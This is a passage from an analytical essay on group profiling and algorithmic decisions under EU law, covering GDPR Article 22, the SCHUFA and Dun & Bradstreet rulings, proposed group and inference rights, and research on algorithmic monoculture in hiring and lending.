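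In 2019, three years before her theory of artificial immutability, Wachter developed the best-known version of this view with Brent Mittelstadt, a colleague at Oxford. Their paper, *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, argues that European law gives people some control over the data companies collect about them, but very little over what companies conclude from it. They call inferences the "economy class" of personal data.

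### Reasons before use and a challenge afterwards

The right would cover two kinds of "high-risk" inferences, those likely to invade a person's privacy or damage her reputation, and predictions or opinions that nobody can verify but that are used for important decisions. Wachter and Mittelstadt give the example of a prediction that Jade will default on a loan in the next five years, which nothing available today can prove or disprove. Most scores in lending, insurance and hiring are of this second kind, so the right would reach most of the algorithmic groups that matter.

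Before a company used such an inference widely, it would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, and why the inference is relevant to the decision and acceptable to use in it. It would also have to show that its data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The duty would apply only to widespread use, because a company has to try a method out to show that it works. People would learn what the company infers about them and why, including any unexpected link, such as one between clicking behaviour and creditworthiness.

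Afterwards, the person could challenge the result. If the company has wrongly recorded that she rents her home, she can send proof that she owns it, and the company will usually want to correct its records. She cannot disprove a prediction this way, but she could argue that the data are irrelevant or incomplete and supply more. Wachter and Mittelstadt want to leave companies free to decide how they assess people, and see the challenge as a chance to persuade them. The right is fairly modest, because a company that gives good reasons and listens to the reply may still refuse to change the result.

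Germany already has a similar rule for credit scores. A scientifically recognised statistical method must show that the data are relevant to the predicted behaviour. A company may not base a score on address data alone, and it must tell people beforehand if it uses their address. A legislature can therefore write such requirements into law, but a company may satisfy them easily. The electricity company's profile, for example, combines a postcode with a car and a range of birth years, so it does not rely on addresses alone.

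### A lender that watches how people fill in a form

Suppose Nadia applies online for a loan of €5,000. The lender's software records that she changed the figure for her income three times while filling in the form. In the lender's records, 9% of borrowers who changed their income figure more than twice later defaulted, compared with 5% of the others. This difference puts her score just below the cutoff, and the lender turns her down.

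Reliability seems the easiest of the requirements to check, but the lender only knows who repaid among the people it accepted. If it used to reject most applicants with irregular earnings, it has little evidence of how they repay. It would have to test the pattern on later borrowers and measure how much the typing data improve its predictions. Suppose the lender can already detect 60 of every 100 future defaulters from income and payment history, and typing data raise this to 62 without increasing the number of refusals. The pattern is real, but the lender has to monitor every applicant's typing for a small gain. Wachter and Mittelstadt think that the harm from using a data source should be in proportion to the benefit, and that a company should not make this judgement alone.

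The lender can give some reason why changes to a stated income are relevant to a loan. An applicant who keeps changing the figure may be exaggerating it, though she may also be self-employed and unsure which figure the form asks for. But if the lender also marks people down for applying at three in the morning, it may have no explanation beyond the correlation. European data protection regulators have warned companies against "over-reliance on correlations" and told them to explain why a profile is relevant to a decision. If courts took this guidance seriously, the lender could probably defend its use of the income changes but not its use of the time of day.

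More data cannot settle whether typing behaviour is an *acceptable* basis for the inference. People with dyslexia or a tremor may correct themselves more often, in which case the lender may also be discriminating indirectly by disability. Even if they do not, the lender is assessing typing when applicants think it is assessing their answers. Some people will feel that a clear notice solves this, and others that nobody should have to type carefully to get a loan. Wachter and Mittelstadt reject the view that a practice is acceptable once people have come to expect it.

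Nadia could reply that she has two part-time jobs and was adding up her wages, and enclose her payslips. A sensible lender would then ignore the corrections. But she first needs to know that the lender is considering them, and it is uncertain whether current law requires the lender to tell her.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA case

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. When a company relies on the contract or her consent, she can still give her point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. These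 rights do not depend on a protected ground. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, connects Article 22 with a fine of €825 million for Uber.

The EU Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks and other businesses. A woman, called OQ in the judgment, had failed to get a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose her data and erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said it only provided information and its customers made the decisions.

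In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the referring German court, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU ruled this way because otherwise OQ could have learned very little about the score. SCHUFA would not have had to explain it because it had made no decision, and the bank could not have explained it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The judges also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

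Scoring is a form of group profiling. According to the judgment, it is based on the assumption that one can predict a person's behaviour by assigning her to a group of people with comparable characteristics who behaved in a certain way. The Court did not object to this assumption, but it required a legal basis and safeguards for scoring. The case went back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law provided that basis. The judges there had serious doubts, because the German rule covers the use of scores but not their creation.

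The *SCHUFA* ruling also makes it harder for a company to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each result. Zuiderveen Borgesius had warned that people often "rubber stamp" a computer's recommendation because they lack the time or skill to question it. Under the ruling, an outside score can count as a decision even if a bank clerk signs the refusal. If the clerk weighs the score against other evidence, Article 22 probably does not apply, although the score may still influence her. Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposed right would cover both situations.

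### What a company has to explain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court considered what explanation people are owed for an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found that she was not creditworthy enough. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and she asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had done the check, to provide it. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not told her enough, but she then had trouble getting the authorities to enforce the ruling.

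The Court of Justice held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation is enough. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company says an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. Austrian law had allowed companies to refuse as a general rule when trade secrets were at stake, and the Court held that EU law does not permit this.

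These rulings would help the woman who has to pay a €1,000 electricity deposit, provided that software alone sets the deposit and the amount affects her significantly. She could ask for an explanation, and the company might tell her that with a different car she would have paid €100. She would then know about the profile, which discrimination law would not have revealed. She could also ask an employee to look at her case, but neither ruling requires the employee to reduce the deposit.

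### A right to contest without a standard

To contest a decision successfully, a person normally has to show that it broke a rule. If she can show that the company used the wrong birth year, it must correct the year and perhaps the decision. But if all the data is correct and she thinks her car shouldn't affect the decision, she needs a rule about which criteria a company may use. The GDPR has few such rules beyond requiring a lawful basis and limiting the use of sensitive data.

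The Court's earlier cases suggest that it did not want data protection law to fill this gap. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked to see his script. In 2017 the Court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. He could complain if, for instance, part of his script had gone missing, but he could not use data protection law to correct his answers or have the examiner's judgement reviewed. This limit is sensible for exams, which have their own appeal procedures. Wachter and Mittelstadt point out that many private decisions have no such procedure, so the right to contest them could become "an empty shell". Their three requirements are meant to supply the missing standard.

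The GDPR does restrict inferences about some topics. Like discrimination law, it lists sensitive categories, including health, ethnic origin, political opinions and sexual orientation, and companies need a special justification to process data that reveal them. If an insurer concluded from Mary's red Opel and her Jack Russell that she was at risk of a fatal disease, she could argue that it was processing health data. Lawyers have disagreed about how far this extends. One German commentator argues that a pizzeria's records of deliveries to a drug treatment centre are not sensitive unless the pizzeria means to infer something about customers' health. In any case, the list does not cover a prediction that someone will not pay her electricity bill.

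### The digital omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing these rules as part of the "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The Commission wanted to rewrite Article 22 as a list of situations in which companies may automate decisions. The new text would also have made clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the proposal would abandon the general ban on automated decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that such decisions could become the default in employment and credit.

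The proposal would also have let companies refuse or charge for some data access requests, for example if the person's purpose was not exclusively data protection. This could affect people like OQ, who ask for their data to learn why they cannot get a loan.

The member states have resisted at least part of the package. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported in March that an early compromise text in the Council, where the governments negotiate, appeared to drop the changes to Article 22, though an early draft is weak evidence of what the final law will contain. The governments agreed their final position on 21 October 2026 and, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, kept the current definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. Negotiations can begin once the European Parliament adopts its own position,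 which it had not done by late October. Until the three institutions agree, Article 22 applies as the Court has interpreted it.

### A rule learned from other people's data

Even on a generous reading, the GDPR gives the electricity customer rights only over her own data. She can ask for her records, but her car, postcode and birth year are all recorded correctly. The profile comes from the unpaid bills of five strangers, which she has no right to see. She cannot correct the 5% figure either, because it is accurate for the group. Wachter and Mittelstadt compare such a model with the metric system. A woman whose doctor records her height as 166 centimetres has rights over that number but not over the centimetre. The comparison describes the law well, but it makes profiles look more innocent than they are, because a profile, unlike a unit of measurement, can lead to a higher deposit.

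Deleting her data would not help her, and could harm people like her. Suppose the company has records of 100 past members of the group, five of whom left debts. If 20 of the reliable members have their records erased, the five bad debts will be among 80 people, and the group's apparent risk will rise from 5% to 6.25%. The next reliable applicant will then look riskier, even though each of the 20 had a good reason to protect her privacy.

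A company may also build its profile from anonymous data. The GDPR covers only information about people who can be identified, so its rights mostly stop applying when the company removes the identifying details, and apply again when it uses the finished profile on a customer. Vedder worried about the same gap in the 1990s, when he described insurers that profiled whole streets. Sometimes a profile can even be applied without identifying the customer, as with a shopping trolley Wachter and Mittelstadt mention that recommends products based on its contents and how fast someone pushes it.

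Vedder also saw that the members of such a group would find it hard to complain together, because they don't know one another. The GDPR lets non-profit organisations complain on people's behalf, which helps with cost and expertise. But these complaints still concern each person's rights over her own data, and in these cases her data are correct.

### Rights for the group, or for the public

Several scholars have concluded that an individual right is the wrong tool. *Group Privacy* (2017), a collection edited by Linnet Taylor, Luciano Floridi and Bart van der Sloot, discusses whether groups should have privacy rights of their own. Floridi, a philosopher of information, thinks they should. He compares most people to sardines. Fishermen want the shoal rather than any particular fish, so protecting the fish means protecting the shoal.

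A church or a trade union can have secrets and decide to defend them. In *From Individual to Group Privacy in Big Data Analytics* (2017), Mittelstadt extended this idea of group privacy to groups that exist only because an algorithm assembled them. He argued that their members have a collective interest in what information others create about the group and how they use it. He wanted this interest, along with each person's own privacy, to be weighed against the benefits of data analysis. Even if such an interest exists, it is hard to say who could defend it, because the group has no leader.

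The Italian legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero offered a more practical answer in *Personal Data for Decisional Purposes in the Age of Analytics* (2016). He proposed that data protection authorities represent the shared interests of people whom companies group together. Companies would have to assess the risks of their data use in advance, including social and ethical risks. The authorities would supervise these assessments and involve the people affected. The GDPR already requires companies to assess the risks of extensive profiling that leads to significant decisions, and to ask for people's views where appropriate. But companies carry out these assessments themselves, and the law does not require them to publish the results.

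The German philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff points out that when a few people disclose information about themselves, they can expose everyone else. Suppose that 5,000 of an app's million users answer questions about depression. The company can learn which patterns of use go with depression and then guess which of the other 995,000 users are depressed. In *Predictive Privacy* (2021), Mühlhoff argues that predicting sensitive information about a person from other people's data violates her privacy if it is done against her will or without her knowledge and leads to decisions that affect somebody's wellbeing or freedom. On this view, the 5,000 users' consent cannot justify predictions about everyone else. Mühlhoff and the lawyer Hannah Ruschemeier have since proposed restricting the purposes for which companies may reuse trained models, so that the company could not sell its depression model to an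 insurer.

Salomé Viljoen, an American legal scholar, doubts that any right of refusal is enough. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), she argues that data are valuable mainly because they show how people relate to others who resemble them. The company's records connect the customer who left a debt with the woman who now pays a deposit, although neither agreed to this or knows the other. Viljoen wants democratic institutions to decide which of these connections are legitimate. These institutions might forbid a use that everyone had consented to, or allow a valuable public use that some people object to.

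| Proposal | Who holds the right or interest | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable inferences | The person the inference concerns | That person, with help from regulators and courts |
| Group privacy | The group itself | A representative, whom an algorithmic group usually lacks |
| Mantelero's collective data protection | People whom data analysis groups together | Data protection authorities, mainly before use |
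| Mühlhoff's predictive privacy | Everyone about whom a model could make predictions | Regulators, through limits on models and their reuse |
| Viljoen's relational theory | The public as a whole | Legislatures and other democratic bodies |

Mantelero's proposal seems the most useful for the electricity customer, because an authority could examine the profile before she ever applied. The authority would also see the whole group, including what share of its members are poor, while each member sees only her own bill. But she would depend on officials who have many other companies to watch and may not think her deposit important. An individual right would still be useful for bringing cases to their attention.

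### Groups that exist for a week

An advertising system may form a cluster and replace it a week later. The people in it could not organise in time even if they knew about it, and the courts are far too slow. OQ complained to the German regulator in October 2018, and the Court of Justice ruled about 270 weeks later, in December 2023, without ending the case.

This is a strong objection to giving each group rights, but a weaker one to regulating the method that produces the groups. The company may use the same data, target and kind of model for years while the groups change. A regulator could ask it to justify that method once, keep records of the groups, and report how much the same person's outcome varies from week to week. A lender would have trouble showing that its inferences are reliable if applicants passed or failed depending on the week.

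### What counts as reasonable

Critics can fairly say that "reasonable" and "normatively acceptable" leave almost everything undecided. Wachter's later article relies on this right to explain when a company has given a good enough reason for using a trait that people cannot control. But the 2019 article does not say which inferences are acceptable either. It specifies who must give reasons and what the reasons must cover, and leaves the rest to public debate.

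Many vague legal standards work. Drivers must take reasonable care, for example, and more than a century of cases has made it fairly clear what this means. But courts have had much less practice with inferences, and two judges could easily disagree about Nadia's typing. Until courts settle such questions, companies might submit the same few paragraphs of justification for every model. Sector-specific rules would reduce this risk. The German rule on address data is narrow, but any lender can understand it. Zuiderveen Borgesius also prefers sector-specific rules, because different values are at stake in, say, insurance and policing.

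Some philosophers would question whether an inference can wrong anyone. *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* discusses an "Inference Principle", according to which a person who waives her right to privacy over some information also waives it over whatever others infer from that information. We seem to accept this in daily life. If a man tells his colleagues that he has given up alcohol, coffee and late nights, he can hardly complain when they guess that he has been ill. But his colleagues need only common sense and what he told them, whereas Nadia's lender needs the records of thousands of other borrowers, and she has no idea what her corrections reveal when combined with those records. Even if the principle is true, it shows only that the lender has not invaded her privacy. It could still be unreasonable to refuse her a loan on such weak grounds.

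### Trade secrets

Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping their models from competitors, and some applicants would use a full explanation to cheat. But EU law defines a trade secret so broadly that it can cover much of what a person would want to know. Wachter and Mittelstadt cite legal scholars who would include a customer's creditworthiness and forecasts about her future life, which could allow a company to withhold this information from the customer herself.

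The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling partly solves this, because a company now has to show its alleged secret to a regulator or a court. Regulators could examine the justification for an inference under the same conditions. But the applicant would have to trust the regulators' judgement, and the open discussion with the public that Wachter and Mittelstadt hope for would be harder to achieve.

### Systems that draw no explicit inference

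A right to reasonable inferences works best when a company can identify the inference it made. Credit scoring usually meets this condition, because the lender predicts whether an applicant will default and then decides whether to lend. Pricing software may set a price without first making a prediction about the customer. It can try different prices on different visitors, find that users of a certain browser keep buying at €55, and charge them €55 from then on, without recording that they are rich, careless or in a hurry.

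Language models create the opposite problem, because they can draw so many inferences at once. If a landlord asks one to read an applicant's emails and say whether she would make a good tenant, its answer may depend on guesses about her age, income, health and nationality that it never writes down. No landlord could list and justify all these guesses beforehand. The experiment with ChatGPT histories found that such guesses can rely on crude stereotypes.

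Wachter and Mittelstadt can partly answer this objection, because they want the law to focus on the outputs of data processing, which include decisions as well as inferences. The shop would have to justify charging users of that browser €55, and the landlord would have to justify rejecting the applicant on the model's advice. This would close the loophole, but the law would then be regulating the decision, as discrimination law already does.

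## The case for individual assessment and against rejection everywhere at once

Nadia's lender could defend its use of her typing with good statistics about other borrowers, but she might object to being judged by other borrowers at all. Hinsch imagines this complaint from a well-qualified young woman who has never considered leaving a job to raise children: "Don't judge me by my group!" A man penalized for his browser could say the same, so the complaint doesn't depend on a protected ground. A second complaint doesn't depend on one either. It accepts that companies will judge people by groups but objects when they all use the same software, because a person rejected by one company is then rejected by all of them.

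### What individual treatment requires

If every judgement generalises, as Schauer argues, nobody can have a right to be judged without generalisations. Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, accepts this and proposes a more modest duty based on respect for autonomy. A decision-maker should give reasonable weight to evidence of how a person has used her autonomy to shape her life, provided the evidence is relevant and reasonably easy to get. When predicting her choices, the decision-maker should also not treat her as incapable of choosing differently.

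Alice's five years of paid bills are evidence of this kind. An electricity company that ignores them and looks only at her car, postcode and birth year fails Eidelson's test. A company that also considers her payment record may pass, even if it still asks her for a large deposit. The test doesn't exclude the car, because she chose that too.

This duty does little for people who have had little chance to build a record, such as a 19-year-old renting her first flat. It also gives companies a reason to collect more data. Years of card payments reveal many of an applicant's choices, so a lender that studies them may treat her more as an individual, in Eidelson's sense, than a lender that asks only for her salary. Demands for individual treatment may therefore conflict with demands for privacy.

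The Danish philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that statistical treatment violates any right to be treated as an individual. In *We Are All Different* (2011), he suggests that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, including statistics about similar people. On this view, an insurer that refused to consider a driver's age would be treating her less as an individual. If the electricity company knows only three facts about a new customer and learning more would be expensive, it can use those three facts without failing to treat her as an individual.

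The two philosophers would often agree about Alice, because her payment history is relevant and easy to check. They differ on whether choices have a special status. Suppose the car and postcode predicted unpaid bills so well that payment history added nothing. Lippert-Rasmussen would see no need to check the history. Eidelson would presumably still want the company to check it, because the customer's own choices produced it. Eidelson's answer seems right for a judge passing sentence, but rather demanding for a company setting a deposit.

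The US Supreme Court relies on the idea of treating someone "as an individual" in cases about racial classification, but Eidelson observes in a later article that the Court has said almost nothing about what this means.

### A Finnish credit refusal

A Finnish case shows how the idea can work in law. In July 2015 the lender Svea Ekonomi refused a man credit for an online purchase. Its scoring system gave applicants fewer points if they belonged to groups in which bad credit records were more common, so men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. *Algorithms in credit scoring*, a summary by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, reports that the company did not assess the man's own finances.

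Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled against the company on 21 March 2018. It based the ruling on gender, age, language and place of residence, and on their combined effect, and called the practice direct multiple discrimination. It also set a fine of €100,000, which the company would have to pay only if it continued the practice.

The missing individual assessment was central to the ruling, but the case doesn't establish a general right to one. Finnish law names gender, age and language as protected grounds. Its list ends with "other personal characteristics", which makes it easier to include unnamed grounds such as place of residence. If the lender had scored the man on his browser and the time of day, the man would have had to persuade the tribunal that these were personal characteristics too.

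The ruling did affect other lenders. FIN-FSA, Finland's financial supervisor, reminded banks that they are responsible for complying with the law even if they buy credit scores from another company. Finland's data protection ombudsman also ordered Svea Ekonomi to explain the logic of its automated decision to the man who had complained, according to the European Data Protection Board's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*.

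### The right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, propose a right that would apply whatever the lender's criteria. They compare it with American sentencing law. In 1976 the Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because a court must first consider the offender's character and record and the circumstances of the crime. Most people accept a landlord's rule against pets even though some dogs do no damage, but an execution is too serious and final to follow from a rule alone.

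Cen and Raghavan ask decision-makers to consider three things: individualisation, uncertainty and harm. Under their proposal, a decision-maker may not presume that an accurate rule suits the person it is deciding about. It must take care to rule out the possibility that she is an exception, and it must take more care when she might suffer greater harm. Where that harm is serious, it should start by presuming that she is an exception.

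Individualisation means adding relevant information about the person. This usually helps, but it can leave a model with too few similar people to learn from. Suppose a lender has records of 10,000 borrowers and describes each with ten yes-or-no facts. Those facts divide the borrowers into 1,024 groups of about ten people. If everyone's true risk of default is 5%, about 60% of the groups will have no defaults, and the rest will have default rates of about 10% or more. The lender would see differences of about 10 percentage points or more between groups whose true risks are identical.

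Some uncertainty also remains no matter how much data the lender has. Cen and Raghavan distinguish uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge, which more data can reduce, from uncertainty about things that haven't been determined yet. A university, for example, can't know whether an applicant will find a good tutor in her second year. In their extreme example, the state locks up a newborn for life because a model predicts that he will commit murder. Even a model that used everything anyone could know on the day he was born would not justify this.

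The more harm a decision could do, the more certainty it requires. The electricity company would need little certainty to charge a customer an extra €50, more to demand €1,000, and a great deal to refuse her electricity. Its profile does poorly by this standard, because nearly everyone who has to pay the large deposit is an exception to it.

Someone who invokes the right doesn't have to prove that the model was wrong about her. Often she couldn't, because the rejection prevents the evidence from arising. A defendant whom a judge keeps in jail can't show that he would have come to court, and Nadia can't show that she would have repaid a loan she never got. Each of them can still argue that the decision-maker wasn't certain enough to impose such a harm.

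The proposal is harder to apply where people compete. A lender that isn't sure about Nadia can lend her the money and accept the risk. An employer with one job and 50 applicants can't presume all 50 are exceptions, because it has to turn down 49. A wrong choice may harm the person it rejects as much as it benefits the person it hires. The right could still require the employer to read each application properly, but it can't require the employer to err on the side of less harm for every applicant.

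### The same rule at every employer

Kathleen Creel, a philosopher, and Deborah Hellman, the legal scholar who thinks discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, locate the wrong elsewhere. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), they argue that a single arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. Suppose one hiring manager interviews only people with purple shoelaces. This is foolish, but the person it hurts most may be the manager, who misses good applicants. A rejected applicant who objected would in effect be telling the manager that he has a duty to pursue his *own* interests more efficiently, and it is hard to see why he would owe her that. (He may owe her something if he advertised different criteria and she relied on them.)

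But if every employer requires purple shoelaces, an applicant who doesn't wear them is rejected everywhere. Creel and Hellman think that shutting someone out of so many important opportunities needs a justification. An arbitrary rule has none, and even an accurate rule may not have a good enough one, because it can serve employers' interests while leaving some people with almost no chances. The complaint is stronger when more employers use the rule and when the opportunity matters more.

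Suppose ten employers each reject 20% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model, the chance is one in five. Each employer rejects 20% in both cases, so nobody could detect the difference by checking one employer at a time.

Even without computers, employers' decisions would not be fully independent, because some applicants are weaker than others. Suppose each employer rejects 80% of the weakest tenth of applicants and about 13% of the rest, which is still 20% overall. Even if the employers shared no software, about 1% of applicants would be rejected everywhere. Researchers studying algorithmic monoculture therefore have to separate people who are repeatedly rejected because of errors in similar software from people whom most employers would have rejected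 anyway.

### Evidence from shared vendors and data

In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues found that models trained on the same data tended to fail the same individuals. Results were more mixed for systems built on one large general-purpose model, and depended on how developers adapted it. Connor Toups and colleagues (2023) then examined commercial systems for text, images and speech on 11 datasets, and found some inputs that every available system got wrong. When one system improved, it was mostly on inputs that another system already got right.

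In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4.2 million real job applications made to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by the vendor pymetrics. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each position, a model compared their play with that of at least 50 current employees to determine whether to recommend them. It did not recommend about 42% of applications, and employers were unlikely to look at those further.

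Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them. If each position had independently rejected 42% of applicants, about one person in 6,000 would have been rejected by all ten. People who send ten applications may choose harder positions, so the researchers compared the results with the rejection rates at the positions people applied to. Total rejection was still clearly more common than expected by chance. A few employers shared the same model, but most of the overlap came from different models using the same game results, which pymetrics reused for 330 days.

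Bommasani and colleagues compared pymetrics with an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Total rejection in that experiment was about as common as it would be if the companies decided independently, which Bommasani and colleagues took as a sign that the excess at pymetrics may be distinctive of centralised screening. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because the economists designed the invented applicants to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability, and that alone makes some of them fail repeatedly. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of ability, so they can't say how many of the 4% would have done the job well.

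For the study, pymetrics also ran its models on 939 randomly chosen applicants, as if each had applied almost everywhere. Every applicant passed at least 52 of the 495 models. But people don't apply everywhere. If they applied only to positions related to their earlier choices, they would need about 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent. For these applicants, employers' use of the same vendor made the job search much longer but did not exclude them from the whole market.

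### Language models that make the same mistakes

Employers increasingly use language models to read applications. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that models from different companies often give the same wrong answers. On one set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Errors overlapped more between models from the same developer, and also between accurate models with no known connection.

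They then had 20 models rate 60 real CVs for 30 jobs, and simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 employers each used a different language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had chosen at random. Some of those rejected everywhere were probably a poor fit, and the simulated employers all advertised the same job, which makes agreement more likely. The newest models in the experiment date from 2024. Today's models make fewer mistakes, but on this evidence the mistakes they still make may overlap more.

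Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested where the agreement comes from. They gave ten models from ten developers pairs of invented applicants in 76 occupations and asked which applicant should get an interview. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. Models that chose at random would exclude about 0.2% of applicants. The "base" versions, which have only learned to predict text, excluded 5.6%. The versions further trained to follow instructions excluded 17.3%.

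Most of this increase seems legitimate, because the finished models gave more weight to skills and experience, so their assessments of who was better qualified matched more often. But they also marked down older applicants more than the base models did, excluding about 20% of applicants over 45 and 14.5% of those under 35. Existing law can address that gap because age is a protected ground in employment, but it does not help a 30-year-old whom nine out of ten models pass over for some other reason.

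### A fixed number of jobs

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that shared software doesn't reduce the number of jobs. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten end up without one, whether the employers use one ranking or 90. Rejection by one employer also doesn't mean rejection by all, because once that employer has hired the top-ranked applicant, the runner-up is at the top of the list for the others. The calculation with ten employers who each reject 20% leaves this out, because it holds every employer's cutoff fixed however many people that employer needs.

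This objection is strong for jobs, but it depends on the number of places being fixed. A lender's cutoff is usually a level of risk rather than a number of customers, so banks can lend to more people if more people qualify. If lenders used more varied models, fewer people would be rejected by every bank. The same applies to insurance and mobile phone contracts. Creel and Hellman's arithmetic therefore fits lending better than hiring, even though most of the experiments concern hiring.

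Even when the number of jobless people stays the same, it matters who they are. Creel and Hellman worry that all the errors will fall on the same person. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a good algorithm's ranking would change as people gain qualifications, so the same people need not lose every year. That may be true of a model that ranks people by their CVs, but it is less reassuring when the model measures willingness to take risks, which a person can't improve by taking a course.

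Hedden and Raghavan also question whether fairness requires giving everyone some chance. The philosopher John Broome thinks people with unequal claims to something should get unequal chances of it, as in a weighted lottery. Hedden and Raghavan find it at least as plausible that the job should go to the person with the strongest claim. But this assumes the ranking reflects the strength of people's claims, and critics of monoculture are mainly worried about people it ranks wrongly.

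Shared rankings even help some applicants. In a simulated job market, Kim and colleagues found that the people who got jobs were more likely to get one they wanted when all employers used the same model, because they had several offers to choose from. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job when employers shared a model, but multiplied it by about seven when employers chose at random. People with little time to apply may therefore do relatively better when employers share a model.

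Employers can also lose when they rely on the same ranking of applicants. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) modelled two firms that each hire one person, using either their own ranking or a more accurate shared one. They showed that both firms may sensibly choose the shared ranking and yet hire worse people overall than if each had used its own, because a second independent ranking can correct for mistakes in the first. The total loss seems limited, though it can still be large for the few people who bear it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper bound on the total loss in a similar hiring model and concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare.

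### Choosing a model at random

Creel and Hellman's preferred remedy is randomisation. Developers can often build several models that are equally accurate but make different mistakes. Suppose 100 qualified people apply to the same ten employers, and three such models each wrongly reject ten of them, with no overlap. If the employers all use the first model, they all reject the same ten people. If each employer instead picks one of the three models at random for each applicant, 30 people risk rejection, but the chance that all ten employers reject any given one of them is about one in 59,000. Each employer still wrongly rejects ten qualified people on average.

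Randomisation makes the employers' selections almost no less accurate in this example. The loss is greater when the alternative models are less accurate, and randomisation does not help people whom all the models reject. The results for language models suggest there may be many such people. An employer could help them only by choosing some applicants at random regardless of their scores, which means passing over people it has reason to think are better.

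Random choice also conflicts with Wachter's idea that criteria should be stable enough for people to plan around. An applicant who fails on Monday but would have passed on Tuesday learns nothing about what to improve. But she has a good reason to try the next employer, which she wouldn't have if all employers used the same model.

### More varied models

Creel and Hellman would also make it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate hiring or lending. They admit this may not be enough, because competing developers often train on the same data. The simulation by Kim and colleagues supports this doubt. Exclusion fell considerably when employers stopped sharing a single model, but using models from several developers instead of one made little further difference. Bone and colleagues therefore suggest that companies make their own data for the later stages of training instead of using the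 same public collections.

That would be expensive, especially for small employers, and variety isn't always worth having. In the same simulation, employers made the best hires with the newest models, even though those models agreed with one another more than randomly selected models did. A large employer could perhaps accept a slightly worse model to add variety, but it would gain little from doing so alone.

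Averaging many models helps employers but does not prevent people from being rejected everywhere at once. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, Hedden and Raghavan found that employers hired slightly better people when they all used the average of many independent scores than when each used its own. But a shared average is still one ranking, so although it would misjudge fewer people, those it did misjudge would be rejected everywhere.

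The argument for variety that Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously is that a system that always picks whoever looks best learns nothing about the people it passes over. In another of their simulations, decision-makers repeatedly chose the option that looked better on past results. Separate groups that didn't share information were collectively more likely to discover which option was better, because some kept trying the option others had given up on. This suggests that if all employers share one record of who succeeds, an unusual applicant may never get the chance to correct it.

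### Individual review and its price

A person could also review each case, which Article 22 of the GDPR already requires in some situations. Whether this is affordable depends on the decision. The 100 electricity customers who fit the bad profile leave total debts of €5,000. If a clerk on €30 an hour takes ten minutes to check each customer's payment history, the 100 checks cost €500, a tenth of the expected debts. The company could then ask most of the reliable customers for the ordinary deposit.

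Individual assessment is much harder in hiring. The positions that Bommasani and colleagues studied attracted 2,404 applications each on average. At five minutes per application, one person would need 200 hours, or five working weeks, to read them all for one position. About 1,000 of those applicants would fail the automated screening. If a person reviewed rejections only on request, and one in 20 rejected applicants asked, the reviews would take about four hours. But confident and well-informed applicants are probably more likely to ask, and a reviewer who can see the original score may simply repeat it.

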